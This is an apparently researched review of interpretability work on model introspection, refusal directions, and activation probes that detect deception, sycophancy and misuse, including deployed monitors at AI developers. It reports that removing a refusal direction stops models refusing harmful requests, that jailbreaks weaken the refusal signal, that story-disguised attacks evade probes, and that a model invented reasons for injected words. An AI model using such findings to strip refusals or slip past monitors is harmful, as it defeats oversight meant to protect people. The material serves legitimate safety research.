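In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked, without mentioning injected thoughts, whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey had added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, Opus 4.1 more often claimed the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector only during the follow-up question did not have a similar effect. This suggests that the answer depends partly on the model's earlier activations, and not just on whether the word fits the text.

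How often a model reports detecting an injected concept depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied any injection in its written answers, although its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work in AI systems raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's ability to identify which of nine concepts had been injected remained limited. Its answers provided 1.05 bits of information about the concept, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification.

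A year of such experiments has not settled whether models introspect. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (December 2026) reproduced existing experiments on a wide range of models and described the results as "fairly messy". Some models may deny having mental states because of how they present themselves as AIs, so a "no" is hard to interpret. Shiller also tested explanations that don't involve introspection, and concluded that they can account for much of the apparent evidence and generally weaken the case that models introspect.

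Shiller considers the question open. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can test directly, and Lindsey's best results came from two of these, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Since similar results in open models may have simpler explanations, Shiller argues that researchers with access to the closed models now have to show that those models are different.

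## What do concept vectors reveal about how models represent refusal?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and most refusals begin with similar wording. Refusal is therefore easy to recognise and compare across many models, which makes it a good test of how much a concept vector can explain.

### One direction in each of thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded activations at the formatting tokens that chat software places between the user's request and the model's reply. The difference between the mean activations for the two groups of instructions is that model's refusal direction.

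The researchers added this vector at one layer while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. The models refused these requests, which they normally answered. When asked for three physical health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide this information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Refusal also depended on the direction, since the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests without it.

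Gemma's reply about yoga contains both a refusal and a claim that yoga is harmful. The harmful instructions used to compute the vector were also the ones that the models refused, so the vector mixes harmfulness with refusal, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where models mistakenly accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. They checked whether the activations in these cases were more like those on refused harmful requests or those on accepted harmless requests. They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply.

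| Mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request therefore reflect whether the request is harmful, and activations a few tokens later reflect whether the model will refuse. In a longer post about the paper, Zhao and colleagues report that they also checked the neighbouring tokens. Only activations at the last token of the request were grouped by harmfulness in every model.

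The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. A test that only checks whether adding a direction causes refusal, like the yoga example, therefore can't distinguish the two.

Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the pattern of mistakes. Activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly, and the model might refuse a harmless request because it has misjudged it as harmful. They tested this by asking models whether a request could cause harm, and to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding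 the refusal direction did not.

This result is stronger evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction usually produces refusals, but here it produced "Certainly", so it must do more than make the model decline. The refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" is a typical refusal word. If that direction also contained some harmfulness, its push towards "No" could hide the effect of that harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude only that it mainly represents the surface features of refusal.

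The distinction between harmfulness and refusal helps explain some failures of safety training. With some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), the model's activations still indicated a harmful request, but the refusal signal was weak. Harmfulness directions also varied more between kinds of risk than refusal directions did, as one would expect if a model recognises several kinds of harm separately but declines them in a similar way.

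Recognising harm is narrower than making a moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested which of the two refusal relies on in OLMo-3-7B. He used differences of means to build a three-dimensional space that separated moral from neutral texts, then swapped larger and larger parts of it between the activations for 42 pairs of matched requests. Larger swaps had a greater effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at that of a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral space. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal seemed to draw on moral content more broadly, so the OLMo result may not hold for other models.

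### Cones of refusal directions

A difference of means yields only one direction per contrast, so it can't show whether other directions would work equally well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025) used gradient descent to look for others. They required each direction to induce refusal when added and reduce it when removed, with little effect on ordinary replies.

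They also searched for whole regions of such directions, called concept cones. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to each other and none of the λs is negative. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where both numbers are positive. Negative λs are excluded because a step along −b₁ would push the model towards complying.

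The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

A cone of refusal directions doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, which the later layers add to get a single refusal score. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or any direction between them raises this score, so a two-dimensional cone of directions induces refusal through one mechanism. The other requirement, that removing each direction prevents refusal, is harder to meet with one mechanism, because each direction accounts for only part of the score. But losing that part could still take a request below the threshold for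 refusal.

Two directions at right angles don't necessarily act independently. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, which gives (2, 2). If a researcher sets the first number to zero before that layer, the second stays at 1. Removing one direction has therefore changed the later activation's component along another direction at right angles to it. Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-of-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

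They therefore proposed a stricter definition. Two directions a and b are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(h, a) = cos(h without b, a) and cos(h, b) = cos(h without a, b)

Here "h without b" is the activation at that layer after the researcher removes b there and at all earlier layers. The definition therefore includes indirect effects that build up across layers.

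After adding this condition to the search, the researchers found several refusal directions independent of the difference of means and of one another. Each had a much larger effect than a random direction, although the effect shrank with each further direction. Intervening on several at once had a larger effect than on one. This is better evidence for multiple mechanisms than the cones are.

Gradient descent may still find directions that rely on parts of the activation space that a model never uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that changing a prompt's text could alter activations along one of the independent directions. They also note that their search may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal, because they trained every direction towards the same target replies.

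### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because they lack information or cannot do what the user asks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 types of refusal in three models. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals based on missing information or ability formed another.

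The researchers then used each direction to steer the models on 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 that did not. They had chosen the prompts so that the unsteered models refused half of each group. The table shows the refusal rates for five of the directions, first on prompts that called for refusal and then on benign prompts.

| Direction computed from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
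| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100%, 97% | 88%, 85% | 96%, 100% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98%, 97% | 92%, 90% | 97%, 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92%, 94% | 65%, 70% | 50%, 47% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 98%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 96%, 100% |

Almost every direction made the models refuse nearly everything, whether or not refusal was appropriate. Differences between directions would be hard to see at such high refusal rates, but Joad and colleagues report a broadly similar trade-off with weaker steering. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which barely changed how often the model refused, either when refusal was appropriate or when it wasn't, so not every direction controls refusal equally well.

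The vectors differed more in the style of refusal they produced. The vector for requests that treat the model as human made it reply that it is not a person, and the vector for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Vectors from safety benchmarks produced moral judgements, professional disclaimers, or warnings about harm and illegality.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect on style while keeping the decision to refuse mostly fixed. They used ten questions that Gemma 2 9B already declined to answer, all about its own instructions, such as its system prompt. Adding the difference of means between harmful and ordinary requests raised the frequency of phrases about harm and safety from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same strength gave 1.1 to 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the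 time, but now said it would not assist in "illegal or harmful activities".

The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect. The direction for questions about the model itself, when added to harmful requests, raised the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. The sample is small, but the effect of the harm direction appeared in all ten prompts.

### A shared core and a long tail

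Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why different directions have similar effects. For each type of refusal, they looked for latents that were active more often on correctly refused requests than on correctly answered ones. A small set of latents ranked highly for every type, while many others appeared for only one or a few, such as latents linked to legal disclaimers or to short replies like "I don't understand".

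The researchers then averaged the directions of the top ten latents for each type and steered with the result. This produced much the same trade-off as steering with the differences of means, while random latents had much weaker and less consistent effects. When the researchers combined the refusal latents active on each prompt, the resulting vectors also closely matched the original directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. This suggests that each refusal direction is a mixture of the shared core and some latents of its own. The labels for individual latents are less certain because the researchers used a language model to write them. Some shared latents were labelled as being about harm on one benchmark and about missing capabilities on another.

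The similarity between the original directions is weaker evidence for a shared core than it looks, because 10 of the 11 directions came from subtracting the same average over harmless requests. If two types of refusal have averages m₁ and m₂, and the harmless average is b, the vectors are m₁ − b and m₂ − b. Even if m₁, m₂ and b have equal length and are at right angles to each other, so that the averages have zero cosine similarity, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain −b. This problem affects the SAE analysis less, because it identifies latents that are more active on refused requests, and steering with those latents causes refusal.

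Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided the problem by giving each type of refusal its own controls. They built 213 sets of four prompts, each on one topic. One set might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model cannot know, and a real private person's number, which it should not share. The other two prompts in each set were closely matched versions that the model could answer.

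The researchers tested three models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. If each direction is split into a shared part and a separate part, the shared part accounts for 85–90% of its squared length. These figures describe clear cases, because the researchers kept only sets of prompts on which all six models behaved as intended.

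Probes transferred unevenly between the two kinds of refusal. A probe trained on safety refusals was right 80–86% of the time on refusals due to missing knowledge, but a probe trained on missing-knowledge refusals was right only 58–63% of the time on safety refusals. Part of the gap could come from the probes' cutoffs, which also affect accuracy. Son and colleagues also found that features specific to each type emerged mainly in the upper layers. They suggest that a model first determines that it will refuse and then determines the reason.

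Refusals probably don't all share a common core. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared safety refusals with refusals of harmless questions under an instruction to refuse everything. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using one to five directions at once. One direction was enough to control safety refusals, and directions found by different methods worked about equally well in Qwen. But those directions had little influence on instructed refusals, and even five directions computed specifically for instructed refusals did not control them reliably.

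The researchers built the two sets of vectors differently, although the replies looked alike and might have been expected to involve the same direction. For safety refusals they contrasted harmful and harmless prompts, while for instructed refusals they contrasted completed replies that refused with ones that agreed to help. The vectors for instructed refusals may have failed partly because activations at the end of a reply reflect its wording more than the decision that led to it.

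### Refusal across languages

The refusal direction seems to represent more than English phrases such as "I'm sorry", because it also works in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. A direction computed from the English requests controlled refusal in the other languages too, as did directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

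The claim of universality applies to languages in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. Yoruba was the clear exception. The three models tested for this complied with 57–83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with less than 10% in English. In several non-English languages, activations on harmful and harmless requests also overlapped more than in English, which Wang and colleagues suggest weakens the refusal signal.

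Yoruba was also the only language in that study with clearly limited resources for training language models. Ivanova (October 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using Qwen2.5-14B. The separation score in the table measures how distinct the activations on harmful requests are from those on harmless ones. It is near 0 when the two groups overlap heavily and 1 when they are perfectly distinct.

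| Language | Harmful requests refused | Refused after adding the English direction | Separation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 95% | not reported | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 75% | 99% | 0.17 |
| Tajik | 8% | 57% | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | 12% | 59% | 0.05 |

A refusal direction computed from Belarusian requests worked nearly as well as the English one across most of the four languages. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests had no reliable effect in any of them, including the language they came from. Ivanova concludes that refusal directions are universal only to a degree, which depends on how reliably the model refuses in the source language.

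A difference of means would be expected to produce this result. If a model accepts most harmful requests in Tajik, then it will answer most requests in both the harmful and harmless groups. The difference between the groups may capture harmfulness and topic but little about refusal. The method filters out harmful requests that the model shows no initial sign of refusing, but this probably leaves few clear examples in such a language.

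Adding the English direction nevertheless raised refusals in Bashkir and Tajik by almost 50 percentage points. The later layers can evidently turn a refusal signal into a refusal in these languages, at least sometimes. An earlier step that produces the signal in response to a harmful request seems to be missing.

The results come from one model and from machine translations that Ivanova could check only through knowledge of related languages. The choice of layer may also have affected the results. The English direction came from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to it. The Bashkir and English directions were most similar at layers 35–40, while the Tajik and English directions were most similar at layers 20–25. Some of the apparent difference between languages could therefore reflect which layers represent refusal rather than whether the model represents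 it.

### Why one control doesn't mean one mechanism

A researcher may be able to control refusal by changing a model's activations along one direction, even if the model doesn't normally produce refusal through that direction alone. A small example shows how this can happen.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, which stand for harmfulness, lack of knowledge and refusal. The early layers set the first two separately. A middle layer then sets the third to the larger of the two, and the model refuses if the third number is above 1. The first two numbers still affect the wording of the reply. After the middle layer, the average activations are:

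| Request | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmful | (2, 0, 2) |
| Unanswerable | (0, 2, 2) |

The difference of means is (2, 0, 2) for harmful requests and (0, 2, 2) for unanswerable ones, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding either vector to an ordinary request after the middle layer makes the model refuse, but the first vector produces a refusal that mentions harm and the second produces one that mentions a lack of knowledge. Both kinds of refusal also depend on the third number. A researcher who studied only harmful requests would find one direction that passes every test of whether it controls refusal, even though the model detects the two reasons for refusing separately.

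In the same example, the direction (2, 0, 2) contains harmfulness and refusal in equal amounts, and no induction test on ordinary requests can separate them. Separating them requires other data, such as harmful requests that the model accepts or unanswerable requests that it refuses.

Real models seem to have something like the third number. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many directions account for most of the variation in activations at the end of the prompt. The participation ratio, the measure used, equals 10 if the variation is spread evenly over ten directions and absent from all others. It was between 8.6 and 14.7 in the four models tested, even though each activation contains thousands of numbers. For tokens inside the text, it was above 33 in the three models with comparable figures.

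Many different reasons for refusing may therefore act through a few shared directions just before the reply begins. Safety training seems to create much of this control. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with its nearest equivalent in the model before safety training. The directions for moral content had a similarity of about 0.76 between the two stages, so they were largely in place beforehand. This fits the idea that safety training adds a narrow control to a model that can already recognise many kinds of harm.

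Similarity between directions is also less informative when activations vary along only a few dimensions. In a space with 15 equally important dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.26 in magnitude, compared with 0.016 in a space with 4,096. In three of the models, Reblitz-Richardson found that similarities as high as 0.41 to 0.51 occurred by chance about one time in twenty at this token. A similarity of 0.5 between the directions for two kinds of refusal is therefore much weaker evidence of a common mechanism if both directions come from the end of the prompt.

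Different internal changes can also produce similar behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared two directions, one from a probe and one from a single SAE latent, that each turned wrong answers into refusals. The probe's direction moved activations towards those that normally accompany refusals, while the latent's direction produced activations dominated by features linked to the opening of the reply. The resulting behaviour was indistinguishable, so a direction's success in causing refusals does not show that it reproduces what normally happens inside the model when it refuses.

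A refusal vector explains the last part of the process well. It identifies a quantity that later layers respond to, and it can predict the effect of raising that quantity. It explains much less about why a particular request triggers a refusal, because several detectors can raise the same quantity. By choosing examples in which harmfulness and refusal did not coincide, Zhao and colleagues made progress on that question that no improvement to the averaging could have achieved.

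Refusal may work differently in reasoning models. Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, the model's own reasoning could turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. The activation at the end of the prompt then represents only an initial tendency. Most of the other experiments here used models from 2024 or earlier with no more than 14 billion parameters, so it is largely untested whether larger reasoning models still have a single effective control for refusal.

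## Do trained probes detect behaviour better than concept vectors?

Trained probes usually detect a behaviour slightly better than a difference of means, but they can do no better, or worse, on data unlike their training data. How a detector combines token scores often matters at least as much as whether its direction comes from training or averaging.

The comparison goes back to research on truthfulness in 2023. Bajwa and Poesio recount that Li and colleagues, who developed inference-time intervention, found that the difference of means steered a model towards the truth much better than a logistic regression probe's direction did. Marks and Tegmark then used the difference of means both to classify and to steer. As a classifier, it was less accurate than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and about as accurate in the two larger versions, but steering with it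 had a larger effect. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared several detectors of deception in Llama-3.3-70B. Logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive replies from unrelated text, but the methods performed more similarly at distinguishing them from honest replies.

These results suggest that probes are better for detecting behaviour and differences of means are better for steering it, which is what we would expect if a probe's weights cancel out unrelated variation. But the studies used different models, behaviours and measures, which could explain the pattern instead.

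### Five detectors in one model

In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. They also varied the pooling, which is the way a detector turns many token activations into one score for the whole text. Some detectors used only the last token and others averaged over all the relevant tokens. A fifth detector learned its own weighted average, known as attention pooling:

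score = a₁(w · h₁) + a₂(w · h₂) + …, where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / [exp(q · h₁) + exp(q · h₂) + …]

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, w is the probe's direction, and q is a second trained vector that determines how much each token counts. Suppose only the last of ten tokens shows whether a reply is sycophantic, and it scores 5 while the others score 0. Plain averaging gives 0.5. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's examples, the attention probe put 0.38 of its weight on the token that repeated the user's wrong answer. Giving the last token here the same weight would produce a score of 1.9.

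The table gives out-of-distribution AUROCs. The deception score combines two sets of scenarios. For high-stakes, the training prompts were synthetic and the test used 2,984 real conversations. For sycophancy, the training data covered cities, translations, companies and general claims, and the test used arithmetic.

| Detector | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | **0.879** |
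| Difference of means, averaged | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, averaged | **0.722** | **0.774** | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high stakes, and the difference of means was best at detecting sycophancy. Only the high-stakes lead is clear, because the 95% confidence intervals of the best probe and the best difference of means overlap for the other two behaviours. The two methods also had nearly equal detection scores on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark.

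Pooling made a larger difference than training. Averaging over tokens instead of using the last one raised the deception probe's AUROC by 0.15, while the best probe beat the best difference of means by only 0.03. Averaging suits high-stakes conversations because the evidence is spread across the whole exchange, but it dilutes the signal for sycophancy, which lies mainly in the final word.

The choice of pooling also affects whether a probe still outperforms the difference of means when the data changes. The next table shows the probe's AUROC minus the difference of means' AUROC, using the same pooling for both.

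| Pooling and behaviour | Held-out data of the same kind | New kind of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token, deception | +0.048 | −0.125 |
| Last token, high stakes | +0.083 | −0.001 |
| Last token, sycophancy | −0.001 | −0.032 |
| Averaged, deception | 0.000 | +0.043 |
| Averaged, high stakes | +0.031 | +0.037 |
| Averaged, sycophancy | +0.042 | +0.023 |

The probe's clear leads on familiar data disappeared on new data when it used only the last token, but it stayed ahead for all three behaviours when it used an average over tokens. Averaging may help because it smooths out the quirks of single tokens, leaving the probe fewer accidental patterns to fit.

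All these detectors would be less useful as alarms than their AUROCs suggest. On held-out synthetic prompts, with thresholds that flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the averaged probe caught 86% of high-stakes cases and the averaged difference of means caught 40%, a much larger gap than the one between their AUROCs (0.993 and 0.962). On the real conversations, they caught 5% and 2%, so neither would have been much use there.

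### Steering with the same directions

Bajwa and Poesio also steered the model with three of the five directions: the averaged difference of means, the averaged probe and the attention probe. They scaled each direction with Marks and Tegmark's method, so that a coefficient of 1 shifted a score by the difference between the two groups' averages. They measured the effect in two ways.

The first was the model's judgment of a transcript. The model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered whether the behaviour was present. Let D be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The normalised indirect effect is

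(D for steered transcripts without the behaviour − D for unsteered ones) / (D for transcripts with the behaviour − D for unsteered ones without it)

If D is −0.5 for honest transcripts, 0.3 for deceptive ones and −0.1 for honest ones after steering, the effect is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so steering has moved the model's judgment halfway from honest to deceptive. The researchers steered only the transcript's tokens, not the question or the worked examples.

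For the second measure, the steered model wrote its own replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 24 replies per setting two scores from 1 to 10, one for how strongly it showed the behaviour and one for coherence.

The table shows the effect on the model's judgment at a coefficient of 2, the largest tested.

| Test set | Difference of means | Probe, averaged | Probe, attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
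| Deception, where only the instructions differ | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Deception, where the replies differ | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High-stakes conversations | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy in arithmetic | 0.40 | about 0 | 0.77 |

In steering, the difference of means had the largest effect for deception and high stakes, and the attention probe had the largest for sycophancy. The detection results were the reverse, with the difference of means doing best only for sycophancy. However, the sycophancy vector that detected best came from the last token, and Bajwa and Poesio steered only with the averaged vector, which suffered from the dilution described above.

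The model's own replies changed much less than its judgments. In the high-stakes conversations, the difference of means moved the model's judgment by more than the full gap between low and high stakes, but the rating of its replies rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. Ratings also barely changed for deception. The effect was larger on synthetic high-stakes prompts like those in the training data, where the difference of means raised the rating from 4.1 to 7.5 and both probes raised it to about 5.3.

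The two measures can even move in opposite directions. For sycophancy in arithmetic, steering along the difference of means with a coefficient of 1 raised the rating from 1.0 to 9.4, while the model's judgment moved away from sycophancy. Coherence fell from 8.2 to 4.2, so some of this apparent sycophancy may have come from damage to the text. At a coefficient of 2, the replies got the lowest possible coherence score. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) similarly found that probes could detect hallucinations but steering failed to correct them in all seven models tested.

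For high stakes and sycophancy, steering worked best nine or ten layers earlier than detection did. This is probably because steering works only if enough layers remain to process the edit, while detection works better at layers that have already combined information from the whole text. A researcher who steers at the best detection layer may therefore wrongly conclude that a direction has no effect.

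Bajwa and Poesio chose both the detection and the steering layers by how well the difference of means worked there. This slightly favours the difference of means, so the probe's lead in detection is more convincing, but the difference of means' lead in steering is less so. They also point out that nobody checked Haiku's ratings against human ones, and that they only tried to induce behaviours, not suppress them. All the results come from one small model.

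### Why larger studies report better scores

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on the scenarios where the replies differ, compared with 0.706 for Bajwa and Poesio's best detector. The gap is similar for detecting high-stakes conversations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Their attention probe reached about 0.96, compared with 0.755 for Bajwa and Poesio's detector on the same conversations.

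Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most likely reason. But they also cite McKenzie and colleagues' scores for the same kind of probe on models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, which were 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916. That gain of about 0.03 is far smaller than the gap of about 0.2 on the shared conversations. Unless size matters much more for those conversations than elsewhere, other choices, such as the layer and the tokens included, probably account for much of the gap.

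McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on prompts that GPT-4o wrote and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and mental health conversations. Of the six kinds of pooling they compared, attention, a simple average, and an average weighted towards high-scoring tokens did best, with only small differences between them. The simple average did best with little training data, because attention pooling has to learn the token weights as well as the direction.

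McKenzie and colleagues' probes did about as well as text classifiers built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used roughly a millionth of the compute, because they reuse activations that the monitored model computes anyway. But when the threshold allowed 1% false positives, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The researchers therefore suggest using probes as a first filter. They didn't test a difference of means, but it would save as much compute, since it also needs only one weighted sum per token.

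### Company reports and the value of labels

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (August 2026) compared probes with concept vectors on sentences from company reports and news articles. Human experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of three topics: the environment, social issues and corporate governance. The comparison covered four language models, for 12 combinations of model and topic.

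Their concept vectors came from a recursive feature machine, the trained method that Davarmanesh and colleagues used for steering, so the results give little direct evidence about training-free vectors.

With the same 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences, the probe was more accurate in all 12 combinations, by 4.3 percentage points on average. The lead was statistically significant in five of them. Part of it may come from the probe learning how much weight to give each layer, while the concept-vector score weighted all layers equally.

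The researchers also retrained the probe with fewer labels. The table gives its accuracy averaged over the four models.

| Topic | Probe, 100 labels | Probe, 250 | Probe, 500 | Probe, 1,000 | Concept vector, 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | 91% | 93% | 94% | 94% | 91% |
| Social | 86% | 88% | 89% | 90% | 85% |
| Governance | 81% | 84% | 85% | 87% | 82% |

A probe with 100 labels was about as accurate on average as a concept vector with 1,000. This shows that a regularised probe can work well with a small dataset, even when each activation contains thousands of numbers. The study doesn't report how the accuracy of concept vectors changes with the number of labels, so it doesn't show which method is better when both have 100.

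The probes were also less sensitive to the prompt around each sentence. Across seven wordings of the governance prompt, accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points for the concept vectors, 3 to 5 points for a probe on the last token and at most 2.4 points for a probe on averaged activations. Much of the variation depended on whether the prompt defined governance.

The probe's average score was also better at measuring how much of a text concerned a topic. The researchers built ten-sentence paragraphs with different numbers of relevant sentences. The rank correlation between the score and the number of relevant sentences was 0.82–0.93 for the averaged probe and 0.41–0.83 for an average of five concept vectors.

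### Probes in production

In 2026, several AI developers described probes for detecting misuse. All of these probes are trained, and none of the reports compares them with difference-of-means vectors, but the problems the reports describe apply to both.

Google has deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) that detectors trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones. Their long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and their long harmful prompts were built similarly, with harmful requests hidden inside.

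| Detector | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

This is an extreme case of the trade-off between averages and maximums described earlier, since a 100-token request is only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. A difference of means would face the same trade-off. Attention within short windows was a better compromise. It also avoided training on long prompts, which had taken 22 times as much compute.

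Across all its tests, Google's chosen probe had a weighted error rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Sending the 8% of prompts with intermediate probe scores to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. Both methods remain vulnerable to deliberate evasion. When an attack was disguised as part of a story, the probe missed it 42% of the time and Flash missed it 21% of the time.

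Anthropic also uses a linear probe as the first filter in a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines probe scores with a language model classifier. The combination can be more robust than either part because the two make different mistakes. In a trial, the full system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. It used less than a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version that ran a language model on every exchange.

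In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (November 2026) trained a small recurrent network on activations from Reflection AI's Beam model. This kind of network carries information forward from token to token. The training set was very large, with over a million labelled passages from conversations in which the model used tools. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the network detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text.

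Detection was still improving at a million labels. With 10,000 labels, the recurrent network did about as well as a simpler network that scored each token separately, and it did better only with more data. On isolated requests, however, the language models were better than the recurrent network at low false-positive rates.

Monitoring with the network also reduced the model's output speed by 4.8% on a shared graphics processor with 64 simultaneous users. An extra processor reduced the loss to 0.6%.

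### When a detector tracks something else

Both methods can detect something that correlates with a behaviour instead of the behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated a question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". Serious situations and alarming words usually occur together in training data, so a detector can score well by responding to the words.

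Whether a probe or a difference of means is more vulnerable depends on how reliable the correlate is. Suppose an activation contains two independent numbers, one for how serious the situation is and one for alarming words. In training, both average 1 higher in high-stakes examples than in low-stakes ones, and seriousness has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The difference of means is then (1, 1), while the best linear probe weights each number by its difference in means divided by its variance within each group. The table shows what happens when alarming words become equally common in both groups.

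| Spread of alarming words | Detector | AUROC on training data | AUROC on new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small (standard deviation 0.2) | Difference of means, (1, 1) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Small | Probe, (1, 25) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Large (standard deviation 3) | Difference of means, (1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Large | Probe, (1, 0.11) | 0.77 | 0.75 |

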